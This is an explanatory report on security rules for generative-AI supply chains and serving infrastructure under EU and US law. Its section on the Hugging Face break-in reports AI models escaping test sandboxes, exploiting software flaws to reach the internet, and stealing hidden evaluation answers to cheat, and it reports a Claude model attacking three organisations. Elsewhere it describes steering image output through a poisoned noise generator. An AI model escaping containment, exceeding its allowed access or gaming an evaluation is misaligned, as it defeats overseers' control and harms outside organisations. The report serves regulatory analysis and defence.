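# Security requirements for the supply chain and infrastructure behind generative AI models

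## What does a generative model depend on besides its weights?

A generative AI model is a machine-learning system that produces new text, images or other material in response to a request. Training produces the model's weights, a file of learned numbers, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Answering a request also requires software to load the file, chips to do the arithmetic, firmware (low-level software that is stored in a device and runs before and beneath the operating system), a source of random numbers, and servers and networks to receive requests and return answers. An attacker who controls any one of these may be able to steal the weights or change what the model produces. Governments, standards bodies and large customers have begun to set security requirements for some of these parts.

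Besides its weights, a generative model depends mostly on its software supply chain and inference infrastructure. The software supply chain is all the code that a system takes from others and the channels that deliver it. The inference infrastructure is the servers, serving software and networks that run a trained model to answer requests.

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured how much code this involves by tracing the dependencies of 48 open-source projects, each with documented production use. The projects declare 4,664 packages directly, and indirect dependencies bring the total to 11,508. The whole stack comes to about 392 million lines of code, with nearly four lines the operator did not choose for every line they did. It covers data collection and training as well as serving, so a machine that only answers requests needs a fraction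 of it. The count understates the layers nearest the hardware because it omits graphics chip drivers, which load only at run time, and the indirect dependencies of C and C++ components.

### A request to a hosted text model

Suppose a retailer's customer-service program sends a customer's question over the internet to Claude, Anthropic's text model. The retailer is the deployer, the party that uses a model in its own work. It controls the program, the instructions sent with the question, and the key that identifies it to the service, but it controls very little of what happens after the question is sent.

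A user's question can reach Claude directly or through a cloud operator. Anthropic sells the model on Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and runs it on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. A gateway at the edge of the network checks the sender's credentials, and routing software picks a group of servers. Anyone who can write the routing settings can change which version of a model answers without touching any model file.

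Routing mistakes can be hard to see. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an error in August 2025 that sent 0.8 percent of requests for the company's Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change later that month increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

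On the chosen server, a program called an inference engine loads the weights into the chips' memory and turns the model's operations into instructions for the chips. It commonly runs in a container, which bundles a program with the libraries it needs. The model provider, here Anthropic, chooses the engine and its settings, although much of the code inside may come from elsewhere. The engine relies on a compiler that translates the provider's code for a particular chip, a driver that lets the operating system use the chip, and the firmware. These come largely from the chipmaker. The cloud operator provides the building, the power supply and the staff who can open a rack. Claude is too large for one chip, so a single answer uses tens of chips or more.

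The chips return a list of probabilities, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A sampler then discards the unlikely tokens and uses a random number to choose among the rest in proportion to their probabilities. Without the random number, the model would always choose the most likely token and give much the same answer to the same question every time.

The engine adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation, so a reply of 500 tokens takes roughly 500 draws. Anthropic's sampler usually keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.99 or 0.999. In another of its 2025 faults, a fast method for finding the most likely tokens on the TPU servers sometimes returned completely wrong results because of a bug in the compiler for Google's chips. A workaround in Anthropic's own code had hidden the bug since December 2024, and the company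 exposed it by removing the workaround during a rewrite. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Neither company's code would have produced the fault alone, so it is hard to say which company was responsible for preventing it.

### An image model on a company's own server

A design firm might instead run Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights anyone can download, on a server in its own building. The firm would then make nearly all the choices that the model provider and the cloud operator made for the retailer, and it would have to do all the checking itself. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns about this added responsibility. CoSAI is an industry project whose contributors include staff of Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

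The firmware comes with the hardware, and the firm can rarely inspect it. But the firm can turn on secure boot, which lets the machine start only software with a valid signature. CoSAI recommends secure boot for self-hosted systems, based on a hardware root of trust, a component that the rest of the machine relies on to check signatures.

Next the firm downloads a container image from a public registry such as Docker Hub, requesting it by tag or by digest. A tag is a label that the publisher can later move to a different image, whereas a digest identifies one exact image, as *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving Engines* (2026) notes in its own list of parts. A firm that uses a tag may install different software next month under the same name. The container includes Python packages, which volunteers and companies publish on open repositories,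 and the firm adds more as needed.

The model file usually comes from a model hub such as Hugging Face. Files in some formats, such as Python's pickle, can run arbitrary code when a program opens them. A firm may choose a quantized copy, which needs less memory because its weights are less precise. These copies often circulate under the original model's name but can give different results.

When an employee types a prompt, the software fills a grid with random noise. The model then removes the noise in steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. The noise comes from a function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, and each run uses a new seed, according to *Reproducibility*, a page in Hugging Face's Diffusers documentation. The seed is the starting value of a pseudorandom number generator (PRNG), a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random. For a picture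 512 pixels square, Stable Diffusion needs 4 × 64 × 64, or 16,384, random numbers.

With a deterministic sampling method, the same starting noise always gives the same picture if the weights, the prompt and the arithmetic stay the same. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) writes the process as x₀ = f_θ(z_T, c), where z_T is the starting noise, c the prompt, θ the weights and x₀ the finished picture. An attacker who replaces the generator that produces the noise, for instance through a poisoned package, can therefore steer the output while the model file stays identical to the official release.

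Many companies work between these two cases, running their own software on rented machines. The 2026 serving experiment, for example, ran Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a Google Cloud machine with a single NVIDIA L4 chip. Google controlled the building and the hardware, and the experimenters controlled nearly everything from the container upwards. The hardware still affected the software, because one of the two engines they compared sets a default based on the chip's memory size. A different chip would have meant a different configuration.

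### Confidentiality and integrity

Confidentiality means that nobody copies secrets such as weights. As an example of its failure, Google's risk map for AI security cites the online leak of Meta's Llama model, which let people obtain the model without passing Meta's licence review. Integrity means that code, weights and outputs stay as their operator intended, and that nobody alters them without authority. It can be lost by accident and without any theft, as happened at Anthropic in 2025, when a misconfiguration on TPU servers put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions.

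Most rules on model security aim to prevent theft, and measures against theft only partly protect against tampering. Encrypting stored weights makes them harder to steal but doesn't prevent someone from changing the sampler or misdirecting a request. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, can confirm that the weights are the official ones, but the output can still be manipulated. Tampering can also go unnoticed for a surprisingly long time. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems its users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An attacker who made only small, occasional changes would presumably be even harder to catch.

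Attackers can alter code in order to steal secrets. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that early in 2026, attackers published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a package for connecting programs to AI models, and used it to collect cloud credentials and other keys.

### The four parts of the AI supply chain

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) divides the AI supply chain into data, model, application and infrastructure. Data includes the training material and any documents a system looks up while answering. The model category covers the architecture, the training process and the resulting weights. The application connects the model to users and other systems, and infrastructure means computing resources, storage and networks. Google's map has the same four groups, and Google gave CoSAI the data behind it in September 2025, according to CoSAI's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to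 Coalition for Secure AI* (2025).

| Part | CoSAI group | Who controls it: hosted text model | Who controls it: image model on own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-facing program | Application | Deployer | Deployer |
| Model file | Model | Model provider | Deployer, once downloaded |
| Framework and packages | Model or application | Model provider selects, outside developers write | Deployer selects, outside developers write |
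| Container and serving software | Infrastructure | Model provider, sometimes with the cloud operator | Deployer |
| Random draw | None named | Model provider | Deployer |
| Chip and firmware | Infrastructure | Chipmaker supplies, cloud operator installs | Chipmaker supplies, deployer installs |
| Data centre | Infrastructure | Cloud operator | Deployer |

Random number generation does not appear in CoSAI's paper, and its place in the scheme is debatable. The generator in an image pipeline is part of a machine-learning framework. CoSAI discusses frameworks under the model, but lists flaws in machine-learning libraries under the application. Google's *SAIF risk map components* classifies framework code as infrastructure because a model needs it to run and it usually ships separately from the model. A pipeline may also use more than one generator. According to PyTorch's documentation, users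 who want repeatable results should seed Python's generator and NumPy's (a numerical library) as well as PyTorch's own.

The random number generator fits best under infrastructure, because it comes with the server's software and is shared by whatever models the server loads. A hardware generator would belong there too. But someone working through CoSAI's lists could check the weights, the application and the servers without checking where the random numbers come from.

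The parts can also be divided in other ways. Guidance from the US National Security Agency and its allies treats models, software, and infrastructure and hardware in turn, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. That division is tidier, but it would put a software generator under software and a physical device under hardware, even though both do the same job.

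### Who could carry a duty, and in what form

Four parties could be held responsible for these components. The chipmaker designs the processor and supplies its firmware. The cloud operator runs the data centre and decides when to install updates. The model provider develops the model and puts it on the market, and in a hosted service it usually runs the engine and the sampler too. The deployer uses the resulting system. One company can have several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips, operates a cloud, develops models and builds them into its own products. The developers of open-source packages are not among the four parties, although both requests depend on their work. Many are volunteers who have no contract with anyone downstream, so in practice a duty concerning their code would fall on the companies that use it.

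CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) names eight roles, with the principle that each component should have exactly one accountable party. For example, whoever serves a model should protect it at run time, using confidential computing where possible. Confidential computing isolates data in hardware so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter it. The roles do not include chipmakers. The framework makes the cloud or platform provider accountable for computing infrastructure, but that provider may be unable to rewrite faulty firmware.

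CoSAI leaves the consequences of failure to regulation, contracts and internal policy. A security duty can take four forms:

- A binding law applies whether or not a company agrees to it, and a regulator can punish a breach. The European Union's AI Act is one.
- A code can help a company to show compliance with a law. Nobody has to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, but a provider can use it to show that it meets the Act's duties for general-purpose models.
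- A voluntary standard describes good practice and binds nobody until a law or contract refers to it. Examples are the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.
- A purchasing condition binds a supplier through its contract with a customer, often a government. A buyer might demand a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components, from the model provider and an independent security audit from the cloud operator. CoSAI suggests both.

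Purchasing conditions can be quicker to introduce than laws, but they bind only the companies that sign the contract. The retailer in the first example has an agreement with Anthropic or a cloud operator, but not with the chipmaker. Its demands about firmware would reach the chipmaker only if every seller in between passed them on.

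## What does EU law require of the infrastructure behind a model?

Four sets of rules in European Union law create security duties for the infrastructure behind a model. In the AI Act, Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, and Article 15 covers AI systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment. The Cyber Resilience Act regulates hardware and software products, and the NIS2 Directive regulates organisations in important sectors, including cloud operators and data centres. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the technical detail for the most capable models, and its measures are mostly meant to stop people from copying the weights.

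| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
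| Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers of products with digital elements | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most other duties | 2.5% of turnover or €15 million |
| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | October 2024, through national laws | At least 2% of turnover or €10 million for essential entities |

The percentages refer to worldwide annual turnover, and for large companies the higher of the two figures is the limit.

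### Article 55 and the most capable models

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate others. Training the original Stable Diffusion took far fewer, so its developer has no duty under Article 55 unless the Commission designates the model.

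Point (d) of the Article's first paragraph, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires a provider to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not define "adequate" or the physical infrastructure of a model. Servers, chips and data centres presumably count. It is less clear whether the requirement covers the inference engine and the container around it, because they are neither the model nor physical objects.

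The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115*, which explains the law but is not binding, lists weights, algorithms, servers and data sets as things to secure "along the entire model lifecycle". A sampler is an algorithm and an inference engine runs on a server, so a provider would struggle to argue that the clause leaves them out. The threats listed are mostly ways of losing control of the model, such as leaks, unauthorised releases and theft. The recital covers tampering with the output only under general terms such as cyberattacks and unauthorised access.

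Article 55 places this duty on the model provider alone, so when Anthropic runs Claude on another company's cloud, it has to obtain the cooperation of the cloud operator and the chipmaker by contract. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Article 15 and high-risk systems

Article 15 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) deals with tampering more directly. A high-risk AI system must be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout its life. It must also resist outsiders who try to exploit vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, it must be protected against attacks such as the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 76* adds that attackers may exploit flaws in the "underlying ICT infrastructure" (information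 and communication technology).

An attacker could alter outputs in this way by replacing an image model's noise generator, as You and colleagues describe in *DiffusionHijack*. But Article 15 would apply only if the model were part of a high-risk system. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the stand-alone high-risk uses. A program that uses Claude to rank job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but the retailer's customer-service program and the design firm's image generator would not.

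Article 25 of the Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies tools, services or components for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The rule exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. It would therefore apply to a commercial supplier of serving software but not to the developers of PyTorch.

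None of these requirements, including the AI Act's clearest rule against tampering with outputs, applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The legislators cited late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. A type of system lawfully on the market before its date can generally stay there without meeting the requirements, unless its design changes significantly.

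### The Code's Security Goal

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, expands Article 55(1)(d) into Commitment 6 and a list of 25 security objectives in Appendix 4. Commitment 6 covers risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft", which is narrower than the recital's list. The drafters evidently had stolen models in mind, but the commitment can extend to tampering, because someone who alters a sampler has usually gained unauthorised access first.

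A provider that signs the Code starts by writing a Security Goal, which names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the provider expects, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. The Code does not specifically name hostile states, so a provider that does not expect a state to attack it could set a lower goal and need fewer defences.

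The provider then carries out the measures in Appendix 4, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. It can introduce them in stages as a model becomes more capable. By the time the model goes on the market, the provider must normally give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules, a report that explains how the measures meet the goal. The report also covers how far the measures match outside guidance, such as the report on securing model weights by the research organisation RAND.

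### What Appendix 4 requires

The first group of measures is ordinary office security, including multi-factor authentication, strong passwords, filters for suspicious email, rules on removable media and regular software updates. The next two groups concern "unreleased model parameters". Read with Commitment 6, this phrase means weights that are not available for download, so Claude's weights are unreleased even though Anthropic sells access to the model.

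The provider must keep a register of every device and location where it stores such weights. The register alone is a large task for a model that runs in several companies' clouds. The provider must also control access to those devices and set up alerts for any copying of the weights to a device it does not manage.

Weights in storage or in transit need encryption "as appropriate", with at least 256-bit security. The keys should be stored in a Trusted Platform Module, a component that keeps secrets separate from the machine's main memory. The provider may decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

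The chips cannot use encrypted weights directly, so the weights are most exposed while the model is running. For this stage the Code lists confidential computing, again "as appropriate", in hardware that can attest to what it is running. Running a large model this way can require particular chips and changes to the serving software, so a provider could conclude that confidential computing is not yet appropriate for its servers. The AI Office would then have to show otherwise. Providers must also restrict data centre access to staff who need it and have the sites inspected regularly for unauthorised people and devices.

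Under the Code, the provider must individually approve each person and program that can reach the weights through an interface, and check these approvals at least every six months. Either a security team must review the interface code thoroughly, or the provider must use automated reviews as strict as any it applies to other sensitive code. The Code also suggests limiting the rate of output, which gives the security team time to notice if someone is copying the weights. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days to copy.

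To protect against insiders, the provider must carry out background checks on people who can read or change the weights, and train staff to recognise and report threats. These measures also cover the model itself as a possible insider. They include sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running code, to prevent a model from copying its own weights elsewhere.

The last group requires providers to show that their defences work. They must hire testers to attack their systems, reward outsiders who find flaws in public-facing services, test the integrity of staff, and monitor all networks and devices for intrusions. They must also get independent security reviews, but only "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a large laboratory with its own security department could decide that it needs no outside reviewer.

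### How much the Code does against tampering

Only three of the 25 objectives are chiefly about altered software or data. One is to prevent attackers from exploiting vulnerabilities, through updates and patches. Another is to check "network software integrity", by rewarding people who find flaws in public-facing services. The third is to reduce sabotage of a model's training and use, and its only listed measure is checking the training data for signs of tampering. That check cannot reveal a poisoned package or a modified sampler, because neither changes the training data.

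Some of the measures against theft also help prevent tampering. Background checks cover people who can change the weights as well as those who can read them, and the interface rules keep out unapproved programs. Attestation would let a provider confirm which firmware and software a machine had loaded, but the Code includes it only to keep the weights private during use, and only where appropriate.

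Appendix 4 does not mention where software packages come from, the firmware in chips and servers, or the source of random numbers. A provider could follow every listed measure and still install a backdoored package like the LiteLLM release of early 2026. Patching might install the backdoor sooner, since the attackers distributed it as a new version.

In the Code's opening recitals, Samwald and colleagues wrote that a risk assessment should take account of the system architecture, other software, and the computing resources available when the model runs. A provider could use that recital to justify checks on its whole serving stack, but the Code does not specify any such checks.

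### Models outside Commitment 6

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for a rule against theft, because stealing a model weaker than a freely available one adds little danger to the public. But altered answers can harm users of an exempt model just as much as users of a stronger one. As downloadable models improve, more of the older models on sale will become exempt, even if companies still depend on them.

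Commitment 6 also ends when the provider publishes the model's weights. It then no longer requires the provider to protect the model on its own servers, even if the provider still sells access from them.

Neither exemption changes Article 55, which still requires adequate protection. The European Union's Omnibus describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and giving no presumption that a company complies with the law. A provider can also decline to sign and show compliance by other means.

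### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation, covers products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software that companies supply on the EU market and that connect to a device or network. Servers, graphics chips with their firmware and commercial serving software can qualify. The Act probably does not cover a chip that a cloud operator designs for its own data centres and never supplies to anyone else. It is unclear whether a file of model weights counts on its own, because the regulation defines software as computer code.

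Manufacturers must deliver products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates. They must also protect programs, commands and configuration from unauthorised changes, in proportion to the risks. This integrity requirement is broader than anything in Appendix 4. Manufacturers that use other people's components must take care that these do not weaken the product, even when the components are free and open-source. Volunteers who publish code without a commercial purpose have no duties of their own, and foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties than manufacturers.

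The regulation also requires manufacturers to draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM) for each product, covering at least the top-level dependencies. In the AI projects that Cesarano and Monperrus examined, listing only those dependencies could omit about six in ten packages. Manufacturers must show the SBOM to the authorities on request but need not publish it.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. An early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reporting rules cover products already on the market, whereas the rules on design and the SBOM start on 11 December 2027.

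A model offered only as a hosted service is generally not a product under this regulation. Remote processing counts as part of a product, however, if the manufacturer is responsible for the remote software and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. Claude Code, which runs on a programmer's computer and relies on Anthropic's servers, seems to meet both conditions. The retailer's program also depends on Claude, but the retailer did not develop the servers' software and is not responsible for it, so the same servers would not become part of the retailer's product.

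Under the European Union's Omnibus, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them.

### The NIS2 Directive

Hosted services come mainly under NIS2, a 2022 directive that each member state implements through its own laws. It covers 11 sectors of high criticality, according to a Commission action plan in the Council of the EU's register. These include digital infrastructure, which covers cloud operators and data centres. The directive does not name AI model providers, but a company that sells access to a model over the internet may count as a cloud provider, because the directive treats software offered as a service as cloud computing.

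These organisations must manage the risks to their networks and systems, handle vulnerabilities, and report significant incidents, with an early warning due within 24 hours. They must also consider the security of their direct suppliers, including the quality of the suppliers' products and software development practices. A cloud operator would have to assess the company that sells it servers, and a chipmaker if it buys from one directly. Companies further up the chain would be checked only if the direct supplier did so. A more detailed Commission regulation from 2024 requires cloud and data-centre operators to keep a directory of their direct suppliers and have a supply-chain security policy.

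NIS2 regulates parts of the infrastructure that Article 55 leaves to contracts, and it covers integrity as well as confidentiality. But its measures apply to the organisation as a whole, and nothing in the directive requires a cloud operator to check that a particular model's outputs are genuine. The Commission has proposed changes to NIS2, but they were still being negotiated when the law firm White & Case wrote *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

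### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, shortly before the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the model hub Hugging Face. The Next Web reported that two models escaped a secure test environment and exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then entered Hugging Face's production systems to cheat on an evaluation by stealing the hidden answers.

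The route out of the test environment was a flaw in software that OpenAI had not written, which makes it a supply-chain weakness. The Code's main measure against such flaws is regular patching, which cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported. The Code also lists sandboxes, but as a way to stop a model from copying its own weights, and the two models could attack another company while their weights stayed on OpenAI's servers.

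Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI both informed EU officials, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). Commission officials confirmed on 31 July that they were in talks with the two companies, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

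### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand technical records, examine models, question staff and order changes, JURIST reported. A company can be fined even if it has broken no security rule. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". Misleading answers carry the same maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

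The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these companies protected their models and physical infrastructure. The main concern was that people or AI could steal a model, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright but sent the security questions only to some developers of the most advanced models.

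In October the Commission confronted OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Virkkunen said that month that the first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission later asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its practices.

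The Office has few people for this work. Agence Europe reported in June 2026 that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The EU's cybersecurity agency also gives technical support, and the Omnibus calls on the Commission to provide enough permanent specialists. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. Their criticism seems fair for the security rules, because an official cannot tell from a written report whether a register of weights is complete or a server's firmware is genuine.

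### Does the Act reach models before release?

The Commission's case against the two laboratories may depend on whether the AI Act applies to a model still in testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that this exclusion clearly covers the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting the agent into service. He thinks the legislators never imagined such escapes.

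A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, agreed that the Office would not police testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU.

Parts of the Act support the Commission's position. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale and use, and Recital 115 mentions serious incidents caused by development. Another recital states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But recitals cannot override an article, and the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so a company testing a model it has never sold may not yet be its provider.

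Under Article 2, the exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This exception seems to be of limited help to the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and neither laboratory meant to test its agents on outside companies.

Scannell's reading fits the wording of Article 2 better for a model still in development. The Commission would have a stronger case if a model was already on sale, or if the company later released it without assessing the risks that arose during development. Lawyers questioned the Commission's power, arguing that both incidents came before the models reached the EU market. However, The Next Web identified one of OpenAI's two models as its flagship, Sol, so the date each model went on sale in the EU could decide part of the case.

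On the narrow reading, Article 55(1)(d) would not require a company to guard a finished model before its release, when the weights may be most valuable to a thief. An attacker could also tamper with the model then, and the changes would remain in the released version. Providers that signed the Code have promised to protect their models throughout development, but the Code is voluntary, so this promise is harder to enforce than a law.

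Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies.

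## What do United States laws and purchasing rules require?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the developers of the largest AI models to publish a security plan and follow it. The plan must cover the weights, but not the software, chips or servers around them. Federal purchasing rules cover more of the infrastructure, but they bind only companies that sell to the government, directly or through a contractor. California has also sued OpenAI under much older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The case may show whether a company can have a security duty that is not in any AI law.

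### Three state laws on one template

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three laws as sharing a core template.

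All three apply to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Later fine-tuning counts towards this total, and the threshold is ten times the EU's. The security clause applies only to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such a model and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

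In the earlier example of the retailer, the duty would fall on Anthropic, which has published a plan under SB 53. The retailer has no duty, and neither does a company that only hosts the model. New York's law also excludes companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Google would have duties for the large models it trains, but not for hosting Claude. The design firm and its copy of Stable Diffusion are far below both thresholds.

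| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security plan due from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Who must have one | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| What it protects | Unreleased model weights | Unreleased model weights | Unreleased model weights |
| What it must contain | How the developer "approaches" their security | "In detail", how the developer "handles" their security | How the developer "approaches" their security |
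| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

### Only the weights

The security clause is the same in all three laws. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the developer's plan (the "frontier AI framework") to address ten topics. One is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by anyone inside or outside the company.

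None of the laws defines "unreleased". They use "deploy" for making a model available to customers, so unreleased weights are probably those that the public cannot download. If "unreleased" instead meant not yet available to customers, the protection would end on the day a model went on sale.

The state laws cover both "transfer", which concerns confidentiality, and "modification", which concerns integrity. In this respect they are broader than the EU Code's Commitment 6, which does not mention modification. But they define a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts, which excludes the sampler, the firmware and an image model's noise generator.

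The clause does not mention third-party packages, chips, serving software or random numbers, but it could cover some of them indirectly. For example, the backdoored LiteLLM release collected cloud credentials, and an attacker might use such credentials to copy weights, so a sensible plan would include checks on packages. The clause would require those checks only because packages offer a route to the weights.

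### A safeguard or a description of one?

Each law requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its plan, but none sets a minimum level of security. The EU Code lists encryption, access reviews and background checks, whereas a developer in California can choose its own measures. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires more detail but does not prescribe any particular safeguard either.

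Even so, a developer must follow its plan once it has published it. A company breaks the law if it promises to verify the signature on every container and then stops, but not if it never made the promise. This gives cautious companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to have a plan from 2028, and the plan must describe their practices, however good or bad they are. Some lawyers see a stronger duty than the text contains, including Nee, who writes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that the law requires developers to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from 1 January 2027. Nee is right to the extent that a developer with no safeguards would have nothing truthful to publish.

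New York nearly adopted a real security standard. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 required "reasonable" cybersecurity protections, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated an amendment that replaced this text with California's approach. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

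Outside standards can still apply, because another of the ten topics is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. If a developer's plan adopts a standard on software supply chains, the state can penalise the developer for not following it, but the developer decides which standards to adopt.

The public may not see much of the security section. All three laws let developers redact what they need to in order to protect their own cybersecurity, but developers must keep the full text for five years and describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

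Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a watchdog group made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026. The group argued that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

### Audits, reports of theft and penalties

Of the three laws, only the Illinois law requires an annual independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted plan and any other material reasonably necessary for the work. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

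An audit could catch a developer that does not do what it says. But the auditor checks compliance with the Act, which mostly means compliance with the developer's own plan. If the plan does not mention the firmware in the developer's servers, the auditor has no obvious reason to examine that firmware.

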